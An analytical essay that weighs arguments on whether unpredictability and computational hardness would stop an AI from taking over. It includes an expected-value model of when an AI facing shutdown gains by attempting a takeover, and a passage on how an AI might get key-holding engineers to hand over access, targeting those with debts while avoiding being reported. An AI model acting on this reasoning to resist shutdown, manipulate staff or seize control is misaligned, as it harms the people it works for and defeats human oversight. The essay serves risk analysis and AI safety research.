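Even if a plan might work, an AI that couldn't tell whether it would might decide not to try. Saklakov's model is a useful starting point. An AI earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it runs, and values a reward one step later at 99% of the same reward now. While it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p at each step. Cooperation is then worth

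1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − p))

which is about 50 when p is 1%. If the AI takes over, it pays a one-time cost C but can never be shut down, and this is worth 99 − C. An AI that has no objection to harming people would therefore take over whenever C is below about 49.

Saklakov assumes that an attempt always succeeds, which leaves out deterrence by uncertainty. It is easy to add. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability q, costs nothing, and leads to immediate shutdown if it fails. It is then worth 99q, and the AI gains by trying only if q is high enough:

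| Chance of shutdown at each step if the AI cooperates | Chance of success above which an attempt pays |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

An AI whose 20-step plan had a 57% chance of success would try it if the risk of shutdown were 1% per step, but not if it were 0.1%. Uncertainty deters an AI that has a lot to lose, but hardly deters one that expects its operators to replace it tomorrow, because even a very small chance of success is better than none. Shutting down AIs more often may make an attempt less likely to succeed, but in this model it also gives an AI that is still running more reason to take the risk.

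The model assumes the AI is indifferent to risk, so only its average estimate of q matters. An AI that thinks q is equally likely to be 10% or 90% behaves as if q were 50%, and unpredictability deters it only if it lowers that average. An AI that valued each additional gain less than the last would be more cautious, and might prefer a secure place in a world run by humans to a gamble on taking control.

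Deterrence also depends on what the AI believes. An overconfident AI may try a plan that is bound to fail but could still do great harm. If many AIs estimate their chances separately, the most optimistic may act even when the average one would not. A deterred AI can also wait. Saklakov finds that waiting is never worthwhile in his model, but conditions in that model never change. If people keep giving an AI more access, its chance of success rises, so an AI that cooperates this year may not do so next year. Deterrence does not apply to gradual handover, because no AI ever has to take a large gamble.

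### Whether hard problems hold back the defenders too

People who want to prevent a takeover also face intractable problems. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to prove that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. It then concludes that no system can be both an AI and safety-critical. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a method that could check every safety requirement would have to solve a problem at least that hard, even in a fixed and finite environment.

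These conclusions need the same caution as the hardness argument. Anyone who rejects complexity theory as a protection against AI because it concerns worst cases can't then use worst-case results to show that safety is hopeless. The second paper acknowledges that its result shows only that some requirements are intractable, not all. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds a similar caveat to the limits that complexity theory puts on advanced AI.

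Engineers can also choose an easier problem, as Drexler's protein designer does. They only have to verify the AIs they build, rather than every possible AI, and they can design those AIs to be easy to check. For example, a hospital could let an AI propose a rota but give it no means of sending messages or changing records. Engineers could then list everything the AI can do. This is much harder for a system meant to do almost any job, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build such systems.

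An attacker needs only one route that works, so defenders who close nine routes out of ten may still lose. But if a route takes many steps, defenders need to catch only one of them, and even small chances of noticing each step add up. Defenders can do better by guarding something that every route has in common. An AI has to run on computers, so people who control those computers and are willing to switch them off don't need to foresee its plan. They lose this advantage if the AI copies itself onto machines they don't control, or if so much depends on the AI that nobody dares to switch it off.

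## Whether unpredictability narrows an AI's lead in long-term strategy

The weaker conclusion of the hardness argument is that an AI's lead over humans would shrink as its plans covered more years and involved more people. An AI might be a far better programmer or chemist than any human and still have to guess about the distant future, as humans do.

### Three games

How much an AI could gain over humans depends on how far human performance falls short of the best possible. AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. In tic-tac-toe, almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better. In chess, the best machine has been stronger than the best human since 1997, so human champions were clearly well below the best possible play. In pinball, nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead, so a machine could beat people only by reacting faster or by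 keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board.

AI Impacts also asks how much skill each increase in intelligence brings. Even if two tasks have the same headroom, an AI might need to be only slightly more intelligent than people to do much better than them at one, but vastly more intelligent to gain the same lead at the other.

Running a company involves tasks like each of the three games. Paying invoices on time is like tic-tac-toe, designing a better engine is like chess, and guessing what customers will want in 15 years is like planning many bounces ahead in pinball. An AI with no advantage at the third task could still win by being better at the second. The weaker argument therefore holds only if long-range guesses decide who ends up with power.

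### A curve that flattens

Barak and Edelman base their case on how forecast error grows as the forecaster looks further ahead. The error eventually levels off at that of a simple rule of thumb, such as assuming average weather for the time of year. A sophisticated model can be much better than the rule before that point, but no better after it. They think economic forecasts behave the same way. They also quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are very easy or hopeless and concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" in between, where effort improves the forecast.

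A simple calculation shows where a better forecaster's lead is largest. Suppose errors double every month until they reach 100%, the error of the rule of thumb. One forecaster starts with an error of 10% and a much better one with 0.1%:

| Months ahead | Weaker forecaster's error | Stronger forecaster's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 80% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 6.4% |
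| 9 | 100% | 51% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

The stronger forecaster's lead grows at first. At six months it can still predict almost exactly what will happen, while the weaker forecaster can predict nothing useful. The lead disappears by the end of the year, as Barak and Edelman say it should. Unpredictability therefore increases an AI's lead at horizons where only human forecasts have failed, and reduces it only after the AI's own forecasts start to fail.

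Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term if it requires planning on the scale of taking over the world. Their examples include founding many companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories undetected. These projects take years, but much of the work consists of decisions about the next week or quarter, where an AI could have a large lead.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* argues that an AI with no advantage in complicated long-term planning would instead choose a short, simple plan that used its strengths, such as breaking into as many computers as possible. In reply to a similar point, Barak says that hacking is a well-specified task, because anyone can verify that an attack works. People could therefore use short-term AI for hacking too, including to find weaknesses in their own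 systems before an attacker does.

### The chief executive and the adviser

That reply depends on Barak and Edelman's view that an AI trying to take over would have to defeat people aided by short-term AI, not humanity as it is today. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, while long-term AI pursues a strategy whose value becomes clear only after years. They therefore think loss of control requires more than a powerful AI with long-term goals. In several key domains, AIs with long-term goals would also have to be so much more useful than other AIs that anyone who avoided them would fall badly behind.

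Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. The advisers might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human executive can understand that reason and later check whether market share rose. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which is justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies that nobody can summarise. Barak and Edelman doubt such strategies would be worth much in business, because unpredictable events would keep ruling out parts of the tree.

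They also expect advisers to be able to explain good ideas, since checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but universities now teach it to undergraduates.

This picture is reasonable for a company that has time to listen to explanations. It is less accurate if the company makes thousands of decisions a day, or if the human executive approves nearly everything the advisers suggest. One commenter on LessWrong asks how easily a "human with AI advisor" would turn into an AI with a human attached. Go is a discouraging precedent because human partners stopped improving the best programs' play, and Barak and Edelman suggest in a footnote that the same has happened in chess. They could answer that neither game has unpredictable events to limit the program's advantage.

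Another commenter thinks that humans with AI advisers would beat an equally capable AI because other people would trust the humans more. For example, a bank may lend to a company with a human director but refuse an AI-run company that answers to nobody. This advantage doesn't depend on unpredictability, and it would shrink if AI-run companies earned trust by always repaying their loans.

### Swedish test scores

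To support the claim that long-term decisions depend less on intelligence, Barak and Edelman cite data on Swedish men from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The scores come from army entrance tests and are in standard deviations above the average:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568,000 |
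| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675,000 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores. They doubt that companies are overlooking cleverer candidates, given how much these jobs pay.

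But this sets the standard far too high. Suppose large companies are run by the one in a thousand men with the most aptitude for the job. If aptitude follows a bell curve, theirs would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If aptitude had a correlation of only 0.25 with cognitive ability, their cognitive scores would average 0.25 × 3.4, or about 0.85, as in the table. An average of three would require a correlation of about 0.9, so hardly anything except cognitive ability could matter. Commenters on LessWrong make the same point that if a job also requires charisma or luck, selecting for those lowers the average intelligence of the people selected, even if more intelligence would help every one of them.

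Chief executives' scores also rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.85. A large company involves more people and usually longer plans, so intelligence should matter less there according to Barak and Edelman's theory. But large companies also pay more and can choose candidates who are better on every measure, so the pattern doesn't refute the theory. A similar explanation applies to doctors, however. Medical schools select students largely by their grades, so doctors would score highly even if their work didn't require high intelligence.

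The data support the more limited conclusion that, among people, traits other than cognitive ability account for most of the differences in who leads. They are weak evidence about an AI that surpasses the best human scores by as much as a calculator surpasses people at arithmetic, because no one in the sample is near that level. An AI might also have some of the other traits, such as patience or a good memory for names.

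### Rules of thumb take skill too

AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have found something interesting but described it wrongly. Barak and Edelman say that beyond the prediction horizon an agent can do no better than rules of thumb, which require only limited skill. AI Impacts replies that finding good rules and knowing how to use them is difficult, so the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to fall. It argues that the marginal benefit of intelligence falls instead, meaning that an agent gains less from being a little more intelligent.

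Any executive can remember the rule "keep some cash in reserve", but deciding how much to keep and recognising the rare year in which to spend all of it take much more skill. These judgements are difficult, even though a more intelligent executive may make them only slightly better than an average one.

AI Impacts also argues that a horizon in years is the wrong measure, because systems differ in how chaotic and complex they are. An astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, while a pinball player can't predict the next few seconds. AI Impacts thinks people with limited AI tools probably couldn't compete with a superintelligence, because people do badly at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. On this view, Barak and Edelman's argument is a reason to expect a smaller gap, but not one close to zero, which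 seems right.

Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who agree that human experts' intuition becomes trustworthy under two conditions. The field must have stable links between what an expert can observe and what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, while picking individual stocks hardly meets it at all. Poker and warfare are in between, because the best moves reliably improve the odds but don't guarantee success. A struggle for power is probably more like poker than like forecasting next year's weather, so a better strategist could have a real advantage without being able to predict each outcome.

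Whether a field has usable regularities also depends on who is studying it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory they could use to decide what to measure. Sotala thinks AI could find regularities in other fields that now seem hopeless to predict.

People are also limited in how much they can keep in mind. According to Klein, a person's mental simulation usually contains about three causes and six steps. Sotala retells Klein's example of a professor who forecast how Poland's transition from socialism to a market economy would go. He used only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate, and did fairly well, while less expert forecasters used two of these and mostly relied on their politics. His main mistake was to expect unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he hadn't foreseen that the government would be so reluctant to close unproductive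 factories. Adding that one factor could have improved his next forecast considerably. An AI could include many more factors and correct each one as results came in.

Sotala concludes that the limits on prediction are real but don't constrain AI much. His best evidence is that the most accurate forecasters in one tournament predicted events 300 days away better than the others predicted events 100 days away. This fits the table of forecasting errors above, but it covers less than a year. His account of expertise also implies a difficulty for AI, because nobody can become an expert without feedback, and the results of a ten-year strategy take ten years to arrive.

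An AI could partly make up for the scarcity of feedback on long-term strategy by combining what its copies learn. If the same system advised 10,000 companies, it could learn from 10,000 results at once, while a human executive sees a handful in a career. But the results would still arrive late, and the lessons might no longer apply if markets had changed by then.

### When small leads add up

Gwern disputes the idea that a small advantage has only small consequences. Any single decision may owe little to intelligence, but over many decisions the luck tends to cancel out and the advantage remains. Suppose two rivals compete in a series of independent rounds, and whoever wins most of them wins overall:

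| Number of rounds | Overall chance with a 51% chance per round | Overall chance with a 55% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% |
| 11 | 53% | 63% |
| 101 | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 99.9% |

A lead that is barely noticeable in one round can therefore be almost decisive over a thousand. Advantages can also multiply. Gwern gives the example of scientific output, which may depend on the product of motivation, intelligence and creativity. If success is the product of ten such factors, an agent that is 10% better at each is 2.6 times as successful, because 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

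The number of rounds depends on how long each decision takes to play out. Someone who makes a new decision every day gets through 1,001 rounds in less than three years, but someone whose decisions take five years has about ten in a working life. An AI that is better mainly at short-term tasks would therefore have both a larger lead in each short-term round and many more rounds in which to use it. This supports Barak and Edelman's argument if people have equally good short-term AI, because each side would have a nearly equal chance of winning the slow rounds that remain. If people's AI is slightly worse, they could lose the contest through thousands of small decisions, even if the opposing AI is no better at long-term strategy.

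The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy raises a related objection on LessWrong. Many chaotic systems have the same long-run averages wherever they start, but she argues that wealth and technology don't behave like this, because they can keep growing and so far show no sign of settling down. A company that doubles its capital this year, for example, can invest twice as much next year. Barak replies that a simple trend best describes the predictable part of such growth, and that complicated rules suffer more from noise. That may well be true of forecasts, but one company can still grow faster than another when both agree on the trend.

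An agent can compound a small edge only if it survives its losses. Suppose a gambler has a 55% chance of winning each bet, and a win pays as much as he stakes. If he stakes everything each time, his chance of having any money left after ten bets is about 0.25%. If he stakes a tenth of his money each time, at the same odds, his money typically doubles about every 140 bets.

Small advantages can compound over many contests, which makes gradual routes to power more plausible but does little for a sudden one. An AI that wins slightly more contracts and court cases than its rivals each year could lose many of them and still come out far ahead. An AI that tries to seize power in one move can't build up an advantage this way. If its chance of success is 55%, there is a 45% chance that people discover the attempt and can shut it down.

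But gradual gains are visible, and people can respond to them. If a rival copies every method that works, its chance of winning the next round returns to 50%. Governments can tax a dominant company or break it up. The table's figures hold only if each round is independent and the odds never change. That is a reasonable assumption for chess games, but a doubtful one when the losing side makes the laws.

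### Learning to plan years ahead

Barak and Edelman also expect AI with long-term goals to be weak because it would be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the reward. If the reward comes only after many actions, the AI rarely reaches it. With a 5% risk of a dead end at each action, only 0.6% of attempts get through 100 actions. AlphaZero could return to an earlier chess position and try another move, but an AI learning to run a real company couldn't return the company to an earlier state.

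They also doubt that an AI would make up for this by learning on the job. They estimate that an average worker reads or hears about two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, while future AIs will probably train on about a trillion. They equate that with five million years of work, although their figures work out to 500,000. Either way, most of what the AI can do would be fixed before it started its job.

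They also argue that people shouldn't expect long-term goals to appear by themselves in a system trained on short tasks. Their example is GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next token of a text. It could repeat the word "blah" a few times at the start, which would make some early predictions bad but the later ones very easy. It doesn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

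A commenter on LessWrong thinks companies might create AIs that plan over longer periods anyway. Suppose an AI that writes software finds ways to make its short-term results look better than they are. Its owners could respond by judging it on longer-term results, which would train it to plan further ahead. Similar pressures would apply throughout the economy, even if the AI at first understood business strategy less well than its owners.

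*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Jacob Hilton, Jie Tang and John Schulman, 2023) measures how the number of training examples needed grows with the horizon. In a toy task based on recognising handwritten digits, this number was the sum of a fixed amount, which depends on the task, and an amount proportional to the horizon. For instance, if a task needed a million examples plus 10,000 for each step of the horizon, a horizon of 100 steps would require two million examples and one of 1,000 steps would require 11 million. That is a large increase, but far from exponential growth. However, recognising digits has no dead ends, so the experiment doesn't test the case that worries Barak and Edelman.

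### Long tasks and distant forecasts

AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it can't reliably measure longer time horizons with its tasks.

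As *The “Length” of “Horizons”* explains, METR's "horizon" ranks the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, which isn't the same as how far ahead anyone has to look. These figures therefore don't prove that AI is moving into long-term strategy. Adding up 100,000 numbers by hand takes weeks but requires no forecast. Deciding whether to sell a house takes an afternoon, even though whether it was a good decision may depend on prices ten years later.

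*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* notes that METR's tasks come from software engineering and related fields, verbal reasoning, and simple arithmetic, areas where current models are especially good. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* adds that the estimated horizon can differ by many orders of magnitude between kinds of tasks. So a model that can complete a 16-hour programming task may still fail at something that takes a person a few minutes.

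*Import AI 453* (Clark, 2026) describes a newer test called MirrorCode, which METR and the research group Epoch built to measure how well AI models can recreate complex existing software on their own. The models recreated programs with thousands of lines of code. This requires persistence and organisation over a long job, but the original program doesn't change while the AI is working, and no opponent is trying to stop the AI.

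Experiments in which an AI deals with people bear more directly on the question. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. It scored more than twice the human players' average. Cicero had a clear lead even though the outcome depended on several people who were each hard to predict. But a game of Diplomacy has fixed rules and ends after a limited number of turns, and Cicero's designers could train it on many thousands of earlier games.

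In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude gave discounts too readily and sold metal cubes below cost. These were basic mistakes, and later models are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about the limits of AI in business. It is even weaker evidence about long-term strategy, because better long-range forecasts wouldn't have prevented these mistakes.

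A direct test of Barak and Edelman's claim would compare companies run by AI with companies run by people who have AI advisers, and check whether the performance gap narrows for decisions whose results take longer to appear. AI agents capable of running a company are too new for anyone to have ten years of such results.

### Barak's later views

Barak teaches at Harvard and now also works on alignment at OpenAI. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), he writes that the best models for software engineering were trained on very general data and are often good at other tasks, and he sees no reason for AI's impact to stay limited to software. In *Six thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he argued that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence, though he warns in the introduction that he is stating his opinions in their strongest form, without hedges.

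Barak goes further in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). An OpenAI model had recently refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long. Barak takes this as clear evidence that the model "can conceive and execute long-term plans". In 2022, he and Edelman had called it an open question whether AI could succeed with strategies that take years, although they assumed for the sake of argument that it could.

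But the refutation doesn't contradict their main claim. A mathematical result can be checked as soon as it is finished, so by their definition it would count as short-term work, however long the reasoning behind it. Outside events, such as an election or a rival company's decision, also can't disrupt mathematical work halfway through. The refutation showed that the model could follow a long chain of reasoning, but their argument was about how useful such reasoning is when the world keeps changing.

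A different passage is harder to reconcile with the 2022 essay. Barak describes attackers and defenders as players in a game. He says that a much more intelligent player could predict its opponent's strategy, except for any random choices, and could also have strategies that the opponent doesn't know exist. The forecasting curve leaves out this second advantage because it compares how well two agents predict the same events. A general who had never heard of aircraft might forecast the movements of enemy infantry perfectly and still lose to bombers. An AI could have a large lead in strategy through options that people hadn't thought of, even if its forecasts were no better than theirs.

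Barak proposes ensuring that well-intentioned people have more computing power than bad actors and use it wisely. This protects against an AI takeover only if their own AI is on their side. He believes that current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that they misread instructions or cheat at a task but don't secretly pursue unrelated long-term goals. If so, people can use one AI to monitor another without expecting the two to collude, even if the monitor is the stronger model. He therefore considers a takeover less likely, but doesn't rule out that more capable models will begin to scheme. If they did, people could no longer rely on AI advisers to help them keep up with an opposing AI.

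## Predicting and persuading people

A bid for power usually depends on what particular people do. An engineer has to grant access, a minister has to sign a contract, and voters have to tolerate the result. If people are inherently unpredictable, an AI might be unable to manipulate them, however capable it is in other ways.

### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson think human unpredictability offers some protection of this kind. According to AI Impacts, single neurons, small networks of neurons and the networks in sense organs can behave chaotically, though each behaves regularly in other conditions. When they are chaotic, a small error typically grows to about 2.7 times its size in less than a second, a period called the Lyapunov time.

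An AI that wants an official to approve a contract could simulate her brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send her the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that this can't work where her brain is chaotic, because even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original after about a second. The horizon formula gives about ten seconds if the Lyapunov time is half a second and the copy is accurate to one part in a billion. Both times are much shorter than the week she may spend thinking about the contract.

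A simulation that diverges from the original could still be useful. Weather forecasters run many simulations from slightly different starting states and count how many produce rain. The AI could run a thousand slightly different copies of the official and choose the message that persuaded most of them. AI Impacts suspects that this may fail too, because a person's possible reactions may be too varied or the probabilities of those reactions may themselves change chaotically, but it makes no strong claim about either.

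Simulating a brain is also hard for reasons that may have little to do with chaos. Biologists have known all the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but AI Impacts reported in 2023 that nobody had yet built a simulation that behaved like the worm, partly because the research lacked funding. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

The chaos argument seems to imply that people are less predictable than they are, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Someone with a dental appointment on Thursday will probably turn up, even though any simulation of her neurons would have gone wrong days earlier. The relevant parts of her brain may not be behaving chaotically, or the chaos may have stable statistics. People can also predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, which works because human brains are alike. That might give human manipulators an advantage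 over an AI, but an AI trained on a vast record of what people say and do can learn many of the same regularities.

Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic. Electrical recordings of the whole brain are irregular, but researchers can tell whether they show chaos or noise only in unusual cases, such as an epileptic seizure. Heninger and Johnson also leave open whether errors grow from single atoms up to a person's behaviour or average out at some level in between. They conclude only that some important aspects of behaviour are probably unpredictable, which "might" make people harder to manipulate.

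A commenter on their article replies that people are easy to manipulate and that many humans are already good at it. This is a strong objection because salesmen and cult leaders persuade people without simulating their neurons.

### One person, a crowd and the odds

Suppose a charity writes to 100,000 people, each with a 3% chance of donating. Even if chaos in their brains makes it impossible for any intelligence to predict who will donate, the charity can expect 3,000 donations, give or take about a hundred. If a better letter raises the chance to 4%, the charity will receive about a thousand more.

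Predicting what one person will do next is a different task from predicting how many people in a crowd will act, or from making an act more likely. Chaos in individual brains mainly makes it harder to predict what individuals will do. It protects people from manipulation only if the manipulator needs such predictions.

The charity can find the better letter by testing both. To tell a 4% response rate from a 3% one fairly reliably, it would have to send each version to about 5,300 people. An AI that talks with millions of people a day could make many such comparisons without understanding why one version works better. It can also adjust to each reply during a conversation, so it only needs to guess how the person will react to the next message.

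Crowds are predictable only while their members decide mostly independently. In a bank run, people withdraw their money because others are doing so, and a small difference at the start can decide whether the bank survives. Elections are hard to forecast for a similar reason. Whatever skews the polls in one region often skews them in the same direction elsewhere.

Averages also don't help much if the AI needs one particular person. If a single engineer holds a key and has a 1% chance of handing it over, the AI will almost certainly fail. If 300 engineers hold copies of the key, the chance that at least one would hand it over is about 95%. But engineers can also report the request. If each one has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of reporting it, and the AI asks them one at a time, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is only about 9%.

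Unpredictability does protect the engineers here, because an AI that knew who would agree could go straight to that person. But a rough guess could still improve its chances a lot. If it approached only engineers with large debts, and each had a 10% chance of agreeing, it would succeed about half the time. Employers have long known that debts and grudges make people easier to corrupt, and looking for them doesn't require a model of anyone's brain.

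### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Human unpredictability could limit AI in another way, if the best humans already predict and persuade people about as well as anyone could. Narayanan and Kapoor defend this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think machines overtook people at chess because people are slow, and that few real tasks depend on speed. In many other areas, they expect a high "irreducible error", which is error no forecaster can avoid because the events are partly random. They believe humans are already near that limit.

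Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, the tasks that involve people have little headroom, as premise 4 of the hardness argument requires.

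Self-interest matters because most persuasion tests require very little of participants. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could give up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so this is weak evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their own predictions are imprecise, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

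The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some error is unavoidable, but there is no reason to think that humans have reached the limit of accuracy. Forecasting has improved repeatedly since the 1980s, as researchers identified unusually accurate forecasters and found better ways to combine their predictions. Someone in 1980 might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. There is also no reason evolution would have made humans as good at forecasting as anything could be.

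This reply shows that Narayanan and Kapoor haven't established where the limit is, but not that the limit is far above the best human teams. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not have much room for improvement.

Speed also doesn't explain every case in which machines have overtaken people. Biochemists tried for about 50 years to predict the shapes of proteins before AlphaFold did it, and thinking faster would probably not have been enough. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AlphaFold is a tool that makes biochemists more capable, since they say that AI isn't more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have its help. But that claim is almost impossible to refute, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Their predictions are easier to test because they allow the humans only simple tools.

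### AI against the best forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so an AI can't have read the answers. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081.

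By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for recent information and combines several models, also ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-market questions.

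Good Judgment disputes this comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they update their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from those old forecasts, and that this becomes less reliable over time.

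Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying. ForecastBench shows them the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough results, 442 did worse than the market price, and none did reliably better once he allowed for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came close. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the best human and machine forecasters may both be near a limit that market prices already reflect. But there may be too few results to detect a small advantage.

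The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because a team of its professional forecasters answers the same questions as the AI systems at the time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the best AI team against the professionals, where zero means that they did equally well:

| Tournament | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
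| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to rule out chance. Four individual professionals still placed ahead of every individual AI, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.1, so averaging more systems did not help.

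AI systems have also done well in open competition. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that a year earlier he didn't think AI was close to the best human forecasters, but now he does, though he works with an AI forecasting company.

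AI has caught up with trained humans at this kind of forecasting but hasn't clearly passed them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up to now. Their explanation, that human forecasters are near the limit, is more doubtful. If it's right, AI scores should level off at about the human level, and it's too early to tell whether they will.

An AI can have a large advantage over human forecasters even if it is only as accurate as they are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI could make forecasts of similar quality about thousands of small decisions every day, most of which no company would pay experts to study.

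These tests cover events that are weeks or months away. All the questions Metaculus scored in spring 2026 concerned events between January and May that year. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. AI developers can practise on older events by giving a model only the information available at the time, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that later information often leaks in and makes the results look too good.

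The tournaments mostly test whether an AI can predict what will happen, but a schemer also needs to know what would happen if it acted. An AI could predict an election as well as anyone and still not know which speech would change the result. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

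### AI against the best persuaders

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 typed conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

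The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a chat about something unrelated:

| Persuader | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
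| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

As coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved so little that the gain may have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was. The AI therefore relied on people's general tendency to change their minds when they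 receive a lot of information, and didn't need to foresee anyone's thoughts. It was more persuasive than the humans in nearly every group of participants examined.

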